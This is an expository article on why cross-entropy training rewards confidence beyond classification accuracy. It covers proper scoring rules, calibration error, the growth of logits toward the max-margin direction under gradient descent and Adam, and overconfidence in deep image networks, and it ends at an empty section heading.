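# What cross-entropy training rewards beyond classification accuracy

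## Accuracy, cross-entropy and the question between them

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. People mostly judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of examples for which the model picks the correct class. They mostly train them on cross-entropy, a smooth quantity that depends on how much probability the model gives the correct class. This works because the two tend to improve together. But cross-entropy keeps changing even after the model classifies every example correctly, and a model can lower it while accuracy stays the same or even falls.

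Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with a large number of adjustable weights. For each input the network computes one raw score per class, a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and sum to 1. Softmax also keeps the logits in order, so the highest-scoring class is always the most probable one. For $N$ examples, with $c_i$ as the correct class of example $i$, the two yardsticks are

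$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k z_{i,k} = c_i\Big], \qquad \text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,c_i}$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the logarithm is natural. Statisticians know cross-entropy as the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. An example adds nothing to it when the correct class has probability 1, about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and an unlimited amount as the probability nears 0.

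### Why training needs a stand-in for accuracy

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss (the number that training is meant to lower) would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. *Training a Classifier*, a set of lecture notes by Grosse, shows why this fails when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes an answer, so the derivative of the error rate is almost always zero and gradient descent doesn't move the weights. At the few points where an answer does change, the error rate jumps and has no derivative.

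Exactly minimising the expected error rate is also typically intractable, even for a linear classifier, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in their textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models*). So practitioners minimise a surrogate loss, which stands in for the quantity they want to minimise, usually because it is easier to optimise.

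Cross-entropy makes a good surrogate largely because its gradient is so simple. For one example with correct class $c$, substituting the softmax formula gives

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

Differentiate with respect to any logit $z_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. Hence

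$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The gradient is predicted probability minus target. A descent step, seen at the logits, raises the correct one in proportion to the probability still missing from it and lowers each wrong one in proportion to the probability it holds. Whether the answer is already right appears nowhere in the formula. The gradient vanishes only at $p_c = 1$, and softmax never reaches 1 with finite logits.

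This gradient is also strongest where the model is most wrong, which other smooth losses do not guarantee. In Grosse's two-class example, the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.0067. Squared error on that probability has a slope of about −0.0066, so the example hardly affects training, whereas cross-entropy has a slope of 0.0067 − 1, or about −0.99.

What does lowering cross-entropy guarantee about accuracy? Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved a bound. When the family of models under consideration is rich enough to contain the best possible predictor (and meets some mild technical conditions),

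$$\text{excess error} \leq \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess cross-entropy}}$$

with "excess" meaning the distance above the best value the family can achieve. A model within 0.005 of the best cross-entropy is thus within 10 percentage points of the best error rate. For narrower families extra terms enter. The bound is a ceiling on error and no more than that: it allows plenty of cases in which the loss falls and accuracy stays put, or drops.

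### Surplus pressure

Suppose two models classify the same example into one of three classes, the first of which is correct, and output the logits (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0). Both choose the first class, so they are equally accurate. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.665 in the first model and 0.99995 in the second, so the cross-entropy losses are about 0.41 and 0.000045. The second loss is roughly nine thousand times smaller, although the second model's logits are just the first model's multiplied by ten.

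Now take two classes and two examples:

| Model | Probability of correct class, example 1 | Probability of correct class, example 2 | Accuracy | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.67 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.49 | 50% | 0.36 |

Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on both examples, while model B gives it 0.99 on the first and 0.49 on the second. A has higher accuracy, but B has lower cross-entropy. Raising the first probability from 0.51 to 0.99 changes no answer but cuts that example's loss by 0.66. Lowering the second from 0.51 to 0.49 makes a right answer wrong but raises that example's loss by only 0.04. Cross-entropy adds no extra penalty when an answer changes from right to wrong.

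In what follows, a loss exerts surplus pressure when it is lower for one predictor than for another with the same accuracy. The ten-fold logits and the step from 0.51 to 0.99 are both examples of pure surplus pressure, and the table shows that such pressure can outweigh a real drop in accuracy. It also applies to wrong answers. The loss is 4.6 when the correct class gets a probability of 0.01 and 11.5 when it gets 0.00001, although both answers are equally wrong.

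Surrogate losses that agree with accuracy at the optimum can still differ in how much they reward beyond accuracy, and at which scores. A loss is called consistent if minimising it over all possible predictors also minimises the error rate. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates the classical result that, with two classes, a convex loss on the model's score is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. Many losses meet this condition, including the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which is exactly zero once the score passes a fixed threshold on the correct side. Past that threshold, the hinge loss treats confident and very confident answers the same, while cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in the correct answer grows.

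### The best report and the best fit

Surplus pressure sounds like a defect, but on a whole population it has a respectable job. Suppose that, among all photographs looking just like this one, "cat" is the right label 70% of the time. A model that reports probability $q$ for "cat" has expected loss

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.7$. The expected loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at $q = 0.51$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$. All three values give the answer "cat" and 70% accuracy, but surplus pressure pushes the model toward 0.7, the true probability.

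This makes cross-entropy a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea back at least to Good in 1952. The logarithmic score behind cross-entropy is also strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution attains the best expected value. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any report that puts the same class on top as the true distribution scores equally well.

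Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that every strictly proper scoring rule recovers the true probabilities in the population, but different rules have different effects in finite samples. A training set is a finite sample, and if each photograph appears in it once, with one label, the observed frequency of that label for that photograph is 100%, whatever its frequency in the world. Average cross-entropy over the set is then lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to every recorded label, including the mistaken ones.

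A model can approach certainty on all its training labels only if it is flexible enough to classify every training example correctly, in which case the data are called separable for that model. Scaling up all the logits, as in the step from (2, 1, 0) to (20, 10, 0), then lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights minimizes it, as *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows for linear classifiers. Cross-entropy therefore keeps falling on the training set as predictions approach certainty, even though the optimum for the population is 0.7.

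Repeated labels and a steady supply of new data both close the gap between lowering the training loss and lowering the population loss, which is the expected loss on new data. If ten annotators label one photograph and seven of them write "cat", the best fit to those labels is a probability of 0.7. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* points out that, as long as no example is repeated, each training step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. From the second pass over the data onwards, the estimate is biased. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) used the difference between training loss and population loss to explain why some networks produce well-calibrated probabilities and others do not. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly, so lowering the training loss was very different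 from lowering the loss on new data, whereas with massive datasets the two are nearly the same. Their theorems concern the population loss, and they offer the application to real networks as a heuristic.

### Measuring whether confidence is honest

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Overconfidence is confidence above that frequency. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ equal-width bins of confidence $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and taking

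$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within a bin. Say that 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.03.

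A model can have a low ECE and still make uninformative predictions. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) also cites several analyses that found binned estimators of ECE biased and inconsistent.

Berta and colleagues split the expected cross-entropy exactly into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible remapping of the model's stated probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, which depends on how much the outputs reveal about the true class, regardless of how well the model states its confidence. Training can lower cross-entropy beyond what accuracy requires by reducing either error. When they tracked both while training an 18-layer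 image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two errors reached their minimums at different times, and neither was at its minimum when validation loss was lowest.

A small example from Błasiok and colleagues shows that a model can have lower cross-entropy than another because it separates the classes better, even though it is worse calibrated. Let examples of class 0 lie evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and examples of class 1 evenly between −1 and 3, with both classes equally common. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, the simplest cross-entropy classifier, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated. Logistic regression can also predict 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher cross-entropy. A strictly proper loss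 is lowest at the true probabilities if the model can represent them, but otherwise the model with the lowest loss need not be calibrated.

### What training pursues, and what a model wants

Cross-entropy training rewards some changes that don't improve accuracy. One simple argument is that this shows training is aimed at cross-entropy itself rather than accuracy. The update rule contains the predicted probability minus the target, but not accuracy. Accuracy alone would also give no basis for favoring the logits (20, 10, 0) over (2, 1, 0), because both predict the same class.

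The argument is incomplete because gradient steps are only one part of training. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* describes machine learning as indirect, in that people reduce one function in the hope of improving another. They often also decide when to stop by checking the error rate on held-out data, so training may end while the derivatives of the surrogate loss are still large. Cross-entropy then determines the direction of each step, and held-out accuracy determines when training ends. This procedure could be described as pursuing low cross-entropy or as pursuing accuracy by way of cross-entropy, or "pursuing" could be the wrong word for arithmetic on weights.

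Some would reject the description of cross-entropy as a surrogate for accuracy. *Deep learning*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, argues that people should think of neural networks as probability models and evaluate them by likelihood. For someone who wants good probabilities, cross-entropy is the actual objective, and what it rewards beyond accuracy is part of the goal. Whether the same formula counts as a surrogate depends on what people want from the loss.

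Any pressure that cross-entropy exerts beyond accuracy is a property of the loss function. Whether it affects a trained network depends on how long training runs, which penalties keep the weights small and what other ways of lowering the loss are available, so it has to be tested by experiment.

None of this shows what the trained model wants, if it wants anything. An ordinary image classifier maps a photograph to logits. It never receives the correct label, so it cannot compute its own cross-entropy on that photograph, let alone act to reduce it. Its weights have the values they do because training lowered cross-entropy, but it does not follow that the network represents cross-entropy as a goal. A claim about the model's aims would need evidence about what the network computes or how it chooses between actions, whereas logit sizes, confidence and loss curves are evidence about the training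 process.

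## Logits that grow without limit on separable data

On separable data no finite set of weights minimises the cross-entropy, so under gradient descent the weights keep growing for as long as training runs. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2017 that in linear classifiers the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and that their direction approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest gap, even though the loss contains no term for the gap.

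### The maximum-margin theorem

A linear classifier for two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, multiplies the input $x$ by a weight vector $w$ and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, which here is $w \cdot x$. The margin of an example (the correct logit minus the other one) is then $u = y\,(w \cdot x)$, and its cross-entropy is the logistic loss, $\ell(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$. If we flip the sign of every input whose label is $-1$, the margin of example $n$ becomes $w \cdot x_n$.

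The theorem assumes separable data, meaning that some vector $w_*$ gives every training example a positive margin. It also assumes a smooth loss that keeps falling towards zero as the margin $u$ grows, with a slope that shrinks like $e^{-u}$ at large margins. The logistic loss meets these conditions. Training is plain gradient descent from any starting weights, with a fixed step size below a threshold that depends on the data.

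Under these conditions no finite weight vector can minimise the total loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its gradient is $\sum_n \ell'(w \cdot x_n)\, x_n$. Multiply that by the separating vector:

$$w_* \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_n \ell'(w \cdot x_n)\,(w_* \cdot x_n)$$

Every $\ell'$ is negative, because the loss always falls as the margin rises, and every $w_* \cdot x_n$ is positive. The sum is therefore negative at every finite $w$, so the gradient cannot be zero there. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero. Both can be true only if every margin goes to infinity, which requires the norm of the weights to go to infinity too.

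The main result describes the weights after $t$ steps:

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that } \ w \cdot x_n \geq 1 \text{ for all } n$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1, which makes it the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine. Its direction maximises the normalised margin, defined as the smallest margin in the training set divided by the length of $w$. The residual $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ in the exceptions, so the $\log t$ term eventually dominates. The limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights or the step size.

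With more than two classes and ordinary cross-entropy, each class has its own weight vector, which grows like $\log t$. The limit is the multi-class support vector machine, in which the correct logit must exceed every other by at least 1. Most linear classifiers also add a constant to the score, called the intercept. If the intercept is treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, the theorem still applies, but the limit minimises the weights and the intercept together, which a standard support vector machine doesn't do.

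### Why the closest examples set the direction

Late in training, each example pulls the weights towards itself with a strength of about $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is its margin. Suppose the weights grow in a fixed direction, so that at scale $g$ one example has margin $g$ and another has margin $2g$. The first then pulls $e^{g}$ times as hard as the second, which is about 148 times as hard at $g = 5$ and 22,000 times at $g = 10$. As the scale rises, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors.

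From then on the weights accumulate a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, and their earlier value becomes negligible by comparison. Because the coefficients are non-negative and every contributing example is tied for the smallest margin, the resulting vector satisfies the optimality conditions of the support vector machine problem. This sketch assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which the full proof by Soudry and colleagues establishes.

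The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If the weights are $g\hat{w}$, the support vectors have margin $g$, so each step increases $g$ by an amount proportional to $e^{-g}$. Solving $dg/dt = e^{-g}$ gives $g \approx \log t$. Each additional unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous one.

### A dataset small enough to work by hand

Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with sixteen points in the plane. The two positive support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the two negative ones are the same points with their signs reversed, and the other twelve points lie further from the boundary. After the sign flip, $\hat{w}$ has to satisfy

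$$0.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 \geq 1, \qquad 1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 \geq 1$$

and the shortest vector that does so is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.707.

The dynamics become very simple with only the four support vectors, starting weights of zero and a step size of 1/8. (Their rule for choosing the step size gives 1/8 on these four points.) By symmetry all four examples always have the same margin, and each step of gradient descent changes it from $u$ to $u + 1/(1 + e^{u})$. After many steps $u$ is very close to $\log t$, with almost no residual:

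| Step | Length of $w$ | Margin of each support vector | Loss per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

Training for a thousand times as many steps doubles the weights, cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand, and raises the probability of the correct class from 0.999 to 0.999999. Accuracy was already 100% after the first step, and the direction of $w$ never changed, so the rest of the training in the table only made $w$ larger, without improving accuracy.

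### Growth in scale and change of direction

Doubling $w$ doubles every logit but doesn't change any prediction. Changing the direction of $w$ moves the decision boundary, which can change predictions on new data even when it changes none on the training set. On the four-point dataset, $w$ points along $\hat{w}$ from the start. On most datasets, $w$ also has a residual term, and $w$ turns towards $\hat{w}$ only because the $\log t$ term keeps growing while the residual stays bounded.

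For example, with a fixed residual of length 1 at a right angle to $\hat{w}$, (0.71, −0.71), the weights are 11.6° from $\hat{w}$ at step 1,000 and 5.8° from it at step 1,000,000. Between those steps, the score of a new point at (−1, 1.3) rises from −0.59 to +0.45. This changes its predicted class from negative to positive, long after the classifier got every training example right. If the point's true class is positive, accuracy improves.

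There is some reason to expect changes of this kind to help on balance. Vardi (2022), in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that standard generalisation bounds favour linear predictors with large margins, so convergence to the maximum margin can explain why these classifiers do well on new data. This convergence is extremely slow. After $t$ steps, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ while the loss shrinks like $1/t$, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. Vardi also reports a proof by Shamir that the classifier generalises well long before it converges, because it already has a large enough margin on enough of the training set.

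### Validation loss that rises while validation error falls

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes over the training data), using cross-entropy, momentum and a constant learning rate. The weight norm here is the last layer's.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
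| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. The norm grew roughly as theory predicts for a linear model, gaining 6.7 as epochs increased eightfold from 50 to 400 and 7.2 as they increased tenfold from 400 to 4,000. Training loss fell by a factor of about 3,300 over an eightyfold increase in epochs, faster than the $1/t$ rate predicted by the linear theory.

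The run is much better evidence for growth in scale than for useful changes of direction. Most of the drop in validation error came while the network was still correcting training mistakes. In this single run, validation error fell by only 0.2 points between epoch 400, when training error was 0.07%, and epoch 4,000. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the network, because it applies to the last layer only if the features feeding that layer stop changing and make the classes linearly separable.

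The validation loss rises because the scores of misclassified examples keep growing in magnitude, as Soudry and colleagues prove for the linear case. If the limiting classifier $\hat{w}$ gets even one validation example $x$ wrong, with $\hat{w} \cdot x = -m$, the score of that example is eventually about $-m \log t$ and its loss about $m \log t$, which grows without limit. The losses on correctly classified examples shrink towards zero and cannot offset this growth.

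Consider 100 validation examples, of which $\hat{w}$ gives 99 a margin of 1 and one a margin of −1, and let the weights be exactly $\hat{w}\log t$. The mean validation loss is

$$\frac{99 \log(1 + 1/t) + \log(1 + t)}{100}$$

The cross-entropy loss is 0.118 at step 10, 0.056 at step 99, 0.070 at step 1,000 and 0.138 at step 1,000,000, while accuracy stays at 99%. The loss is lowest at step 99, when the classifier's confidence, $t/(1+t)$, equals its accuracy. After that, confidence keeps rising above 99%, which increases the loss.

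Soudry and colleagues advise practitioners to decide when to stop training by looking at validation error instead of validation loss, since the rising loss reflects larger weights and the classifier may still be improving. This is good advice for someone who only needs the class with the highest logit, but for someone who uses the probabilities, the rising loss means they are getting worse. The same problem appears as overconfidence in large image classifiers.

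### Other losses and larger steps

Logits grow without limit under any loss that keeps falling as margins rise, but whether the weights converge to the maximum-margin direction also depends on how quickly the slope of the loss shrinks. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent still converges to that direction if the slope eventually shrinks faster than every inverse power of the margin, provided that the loss goes to zero and the weights and gradients each converge in direction. With a polynomial tail, gradient descent generally doesn't converge to the maximum-margin direction.

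In the earlier two-example comparison, if the slope shrinks like $u^{-3}$, an example with margin $g$ gets $2^3 = 8$ times as much weight in the gradient as one with margin $2g$, at every scale. The farther example therefore keeps contributing, and the support vectors never dominate the gradient. The hinge loss is flat beyond a fixed margin, so training with it typically stops at a finite point that depends on the initialization.

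Nacson and colleagues found that, among the losses they analysed, exponential tails give the fastest convergence to the maximum margin at a fixed step size, but the rate is still only $1/\log t$. Most of the delay comes from the vanishing gradient. When they increased the step size in inverse proportion to the gradient, the rate for the exponential loss improved to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$.

The original theorem requires small steps, but practitioners often use steps so large that the training loss oscillates as it falls. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, removed this restriction for the logistic loss. They proved that with any constant step size, and under some conditions on the support vectors, the loss still falls like $1/t$ in the long run and the weights still turn towards the maximum-margin direction. The exponential loss $e^{-u}$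 has the same tail, but they proved that on a dataset of two examples, large steps make it go to infinity, with the second weight changing sign at every step. The two losses behave differently because, at negative margins, the slope of the exponential loss grows without limit, so one bad step can cause a worse one, whereas the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size.

### Adam and the choice of optimiser

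Adam is one of the most widely used variants of gradient descent for training neural networks. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the gradient's square, then moves the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. When gradients change slowly, that ratio is close to +1 or −1, so all the weights move by about the same amount, however small their gradients are.

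A single positive example at (2, 1) shows how the choice of optimiser affects the direction of the weights. From zero weights, gradient descent moves along (2, 1), while Adam's sign-like steps move along (1, 1). Both directions classify the example correctly, but they classify a new point at (−1, 1.5) differently, because (2, 1) gives it a score of −0.5 and (1, 1) gives it +0.5. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean length of $w$, and Adam maximises it relative to the max-norm, the size of the largest single weight.

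*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves the general version for full-batch training with a shrinking step size. Adam also makes the logits grow much faster than gradient descent does. Gradient descent's updates shrink with the gradient, whereas Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, which largely cancels the shrinkage. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the paper's bound on the loss implies margins that grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, compared with $\log t$ under gradient descent. After a million steps, $\sqrt{t}$ is 1,000 and $\log t$ is about 13.8.

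Zhang and colleagues' proof omits the small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that real implementations add to the denominator of Adam's update to avoid dividing by zero. This constant changes the limit because, once the gradients are much smaller than it, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, which favours the Euclidean margin, as Wang and colleagues had shown in 2022. Zhang and colleagues replied that people seldom train long enough for this to matter.

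Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, largely reconcile the two results by working out how long each stage lasts. With a stability constant $\epsilon$ and a step size that again shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, Adam's updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$. Reaching a fixed Euclidean margin larger than any max-norm solution attains takes a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the first expression is about 340 and $1/\epsilon$ is a hundred million, though the constants and the exponent depend on the data. Reaching that margin takes so long because the weights are already large when the updates start to resemble gradient descent's. Changing the direction of a large weight vector requires a lot of movement, and from then on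 the weights move only logarithmically.

In experiments on eight synthetic datasets of 64 examples each, with the smallest constant tested ($10^{-11}$), about 83% of the gap between the max-norm and Euclidean solutions remained after the updates had become strongly gradient-like. The max-norm result therefore looks more relevant in practice for full-batch Adam. The late turn towards the Euclidean solution can raise or lower accuracy on new data, depending on the data distribution.

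Practitioners rarely use full batches, however, and Baek, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that batch size also affects which solution Adam approaches. They analysed Adam with one example per step and no stability constant. One of their datasets consists of the points (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all labelled positive. The coordinates of each point have equal magnitude, so its squared gradient is the same for every weight. The running average of squared gradients is therefore also the same for every weight, and dividing by it no longer adjusts weights individually. On data like these, one-example Adam provably converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction (if the loss goes to zero and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate), while full-batch Adam converges to the max-norm one.

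On ten random Gaussian points, Adam with a batch size of one approached neither solution, although it ended up closer to the Euclidean one than full-batch Adam did. By contrast, Baek and colleagues found that Signum, an optimiser that steps by the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size if the averaging is long enough. The same loss function drives the logits upwards in all these cases, but the optimiser and batch size help to determine which classifier results, which makes it harder to infer a goal from the loss.

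### Deep networks

Most of these theorems concern linear models. Vardi summarises the main extension to deep networks, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. For example, doubling every weight in a plain network with three layers of weights multiplies the logits by eight. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer.

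The results assume gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. If such training gets the loss of a homogeneous network low enough, the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit and their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to the length of the full weight vector. This is a weaker conclusion than in the linear case, because a point can satisfy those conditions without being even a local optimum, just as a function can have zero slope at a point that isn't a minimum. Vardi also considers it unclear whether the known bounds based on margins in parameter space are tight enough to explain how well real networks generalise. Residual networks, which have skip connections, fell outside the theory, and in 2022 he described their implicit bias as not well understood.

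### What makes the growth stop

Weight decay stops this growth by adding a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss. The benefit of a larger margin shrinks exponentially while the penalty keeps rising, so the total loss is lowest at a finite weight size. On the four support vectors from before, with $w = u\hat{w}$, the total is $4\log(1 + e^{-u}) + \lambda u^2/2$. It is lowest at a margin of 6.4 for $\lambda = 0.001$, and reducing $\lambda$ a hundredfold to 0.00001 raises that margin only to 10.5.

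Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and others that the penalised solution approaches the maximum-margin direction as $\lambda$ goes to zero. At any fixed positive $\lambda$, the solution is finite and generally points in a different direction. For AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay, Zhang and colleagues cite a result that if the weights converge, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight.

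Data that the model cannot separate can also stop the growth. If every direction gets some example wrong, then scaling up the weights in any direction eventually raises the loss on the misclassified examples by more than it lowers the loss on the rest. For a photograph that seven annotators in ten label "cat", the best logit difference is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, and a larger difference raises the loss. A mislabelled example does not by itself stop the growth, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit the wrong label and still separate the data. Even in a linear model, the weights can still go to infinity if part of the data is separable in a direction that leaves the rest unaffected. Large steps are also riskier on non-separable data. Wu and colleagues contrast their own guarantee with a 2023 analysis of such data, in which gradient descent diverges once the step size is large enough.

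A more recent approach keeps the logarithmic score but applies it to a series of predictions. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent network that starts from equal probabilities for all classes and revises them step by step. The reward at each step is the increase in the log-probability of the correct class, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Apart from a constant, the discounted rewards sum to the expected log-probability of the correct class at a random stopping time. With the paper's $\gamma = 0.8$, the first prediction gets a weight of 0.2, the second 0.16, and so on.

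The same final layer produces every one of these predictions, including the first few, when the network has not yet separated the classes. Suppose that the first prediction is right for 60% of examples and all later ones are right for every example, and that every prediction has a margin of $s$ in one direction or the other. Of the total weight, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 then falls on wrong answers. The expected loss is

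$$0.92\log(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.08\log(1 + e^{s})$$

which is lowest at $s = \log(0.92/0.08)$, or about 2.4. A larger scale would improve the later predictions slightly and make the early mistakes much more expensive. The result is a finite target for the logits, which label smoothing achieves by changing the labels. Kallel and colleagues prove the general statement for features that are bounded and fixed, with an early step at which the classes are inseparable in a strong sense. In practice the features are still being learned, and if the network came to separate the classes at the very first step, the argument would no longer apply.

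On CIFAR-10, the method reached 93.05% test accuracy with an ECE of 0.035, compared with 92.57% and 0.059 for ordinary cross-entropy training. On ImageWoof, a harder set of dog photographs, its ECE was 0.049, compared with 0.102. The method needed 2,000 epochs, compared with 300 for the ordinary networks. The extra training probably doesn't explain the better calibration, since longer training on cross-entropy tends to make overconfidence worse.

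It is less clear that the finite logit scale explains the better calibration. PonderNet, one of the baselines, uses the same recurrent module and learns a distribution of stopping times that a penalty keeps close to a geometric distribution. One might therefore expect some of the same restraint on its logits, yet its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.059, no better than ordinary training. The gain may come as much from reinforcement learning itself, in which the network samples its predictions during training and becomes confident only slowly.

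## Overconfidence in large image classifiers

As a linear classifier keeps training on separable data, it becomes more confident on new examples, including those it gets wrong. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found the same overconfidence in the leading image networks of the time. This was surprising because a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems.

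Guo and colleagues' main comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, got 44.9% of the test images wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet (a network with skip connections, which let signals bypass layers) got only 27.8% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%. The ResNet's accuracy was 72%, so if it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 89%. ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tried, across different kinds of network.

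### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied one factor at a time to find out what had changed since LeNet. They trained ResNets of different depths with 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer, then 14-layer ResNets with different numbers of filters per layer. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, even though larger networks can make fewer errors.

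Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training so that their average and spread stay stable. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved its accuracy but worsened its calibration, at both high and low learning rates. Guo and colleagues could not pinpoint why.

The effect of weight decay is easier to connect to theory, since a penalty on large weights limits how far logits can grow. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Practitioners who tuned for accuracy would therefore have chosen too little weight decay for well-calibrated probabilities, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 did use about a tenth as much as earlier models.

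Guo and colleagues write that they cannot claim causality. Each experiment changed one setting, so it seems fair to attribute the change in ECE in that network to that setting. But the experiments don't establish the mechanism, or how much each setting contributed to the difference between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet.

### Error falls while cross-entropy rises

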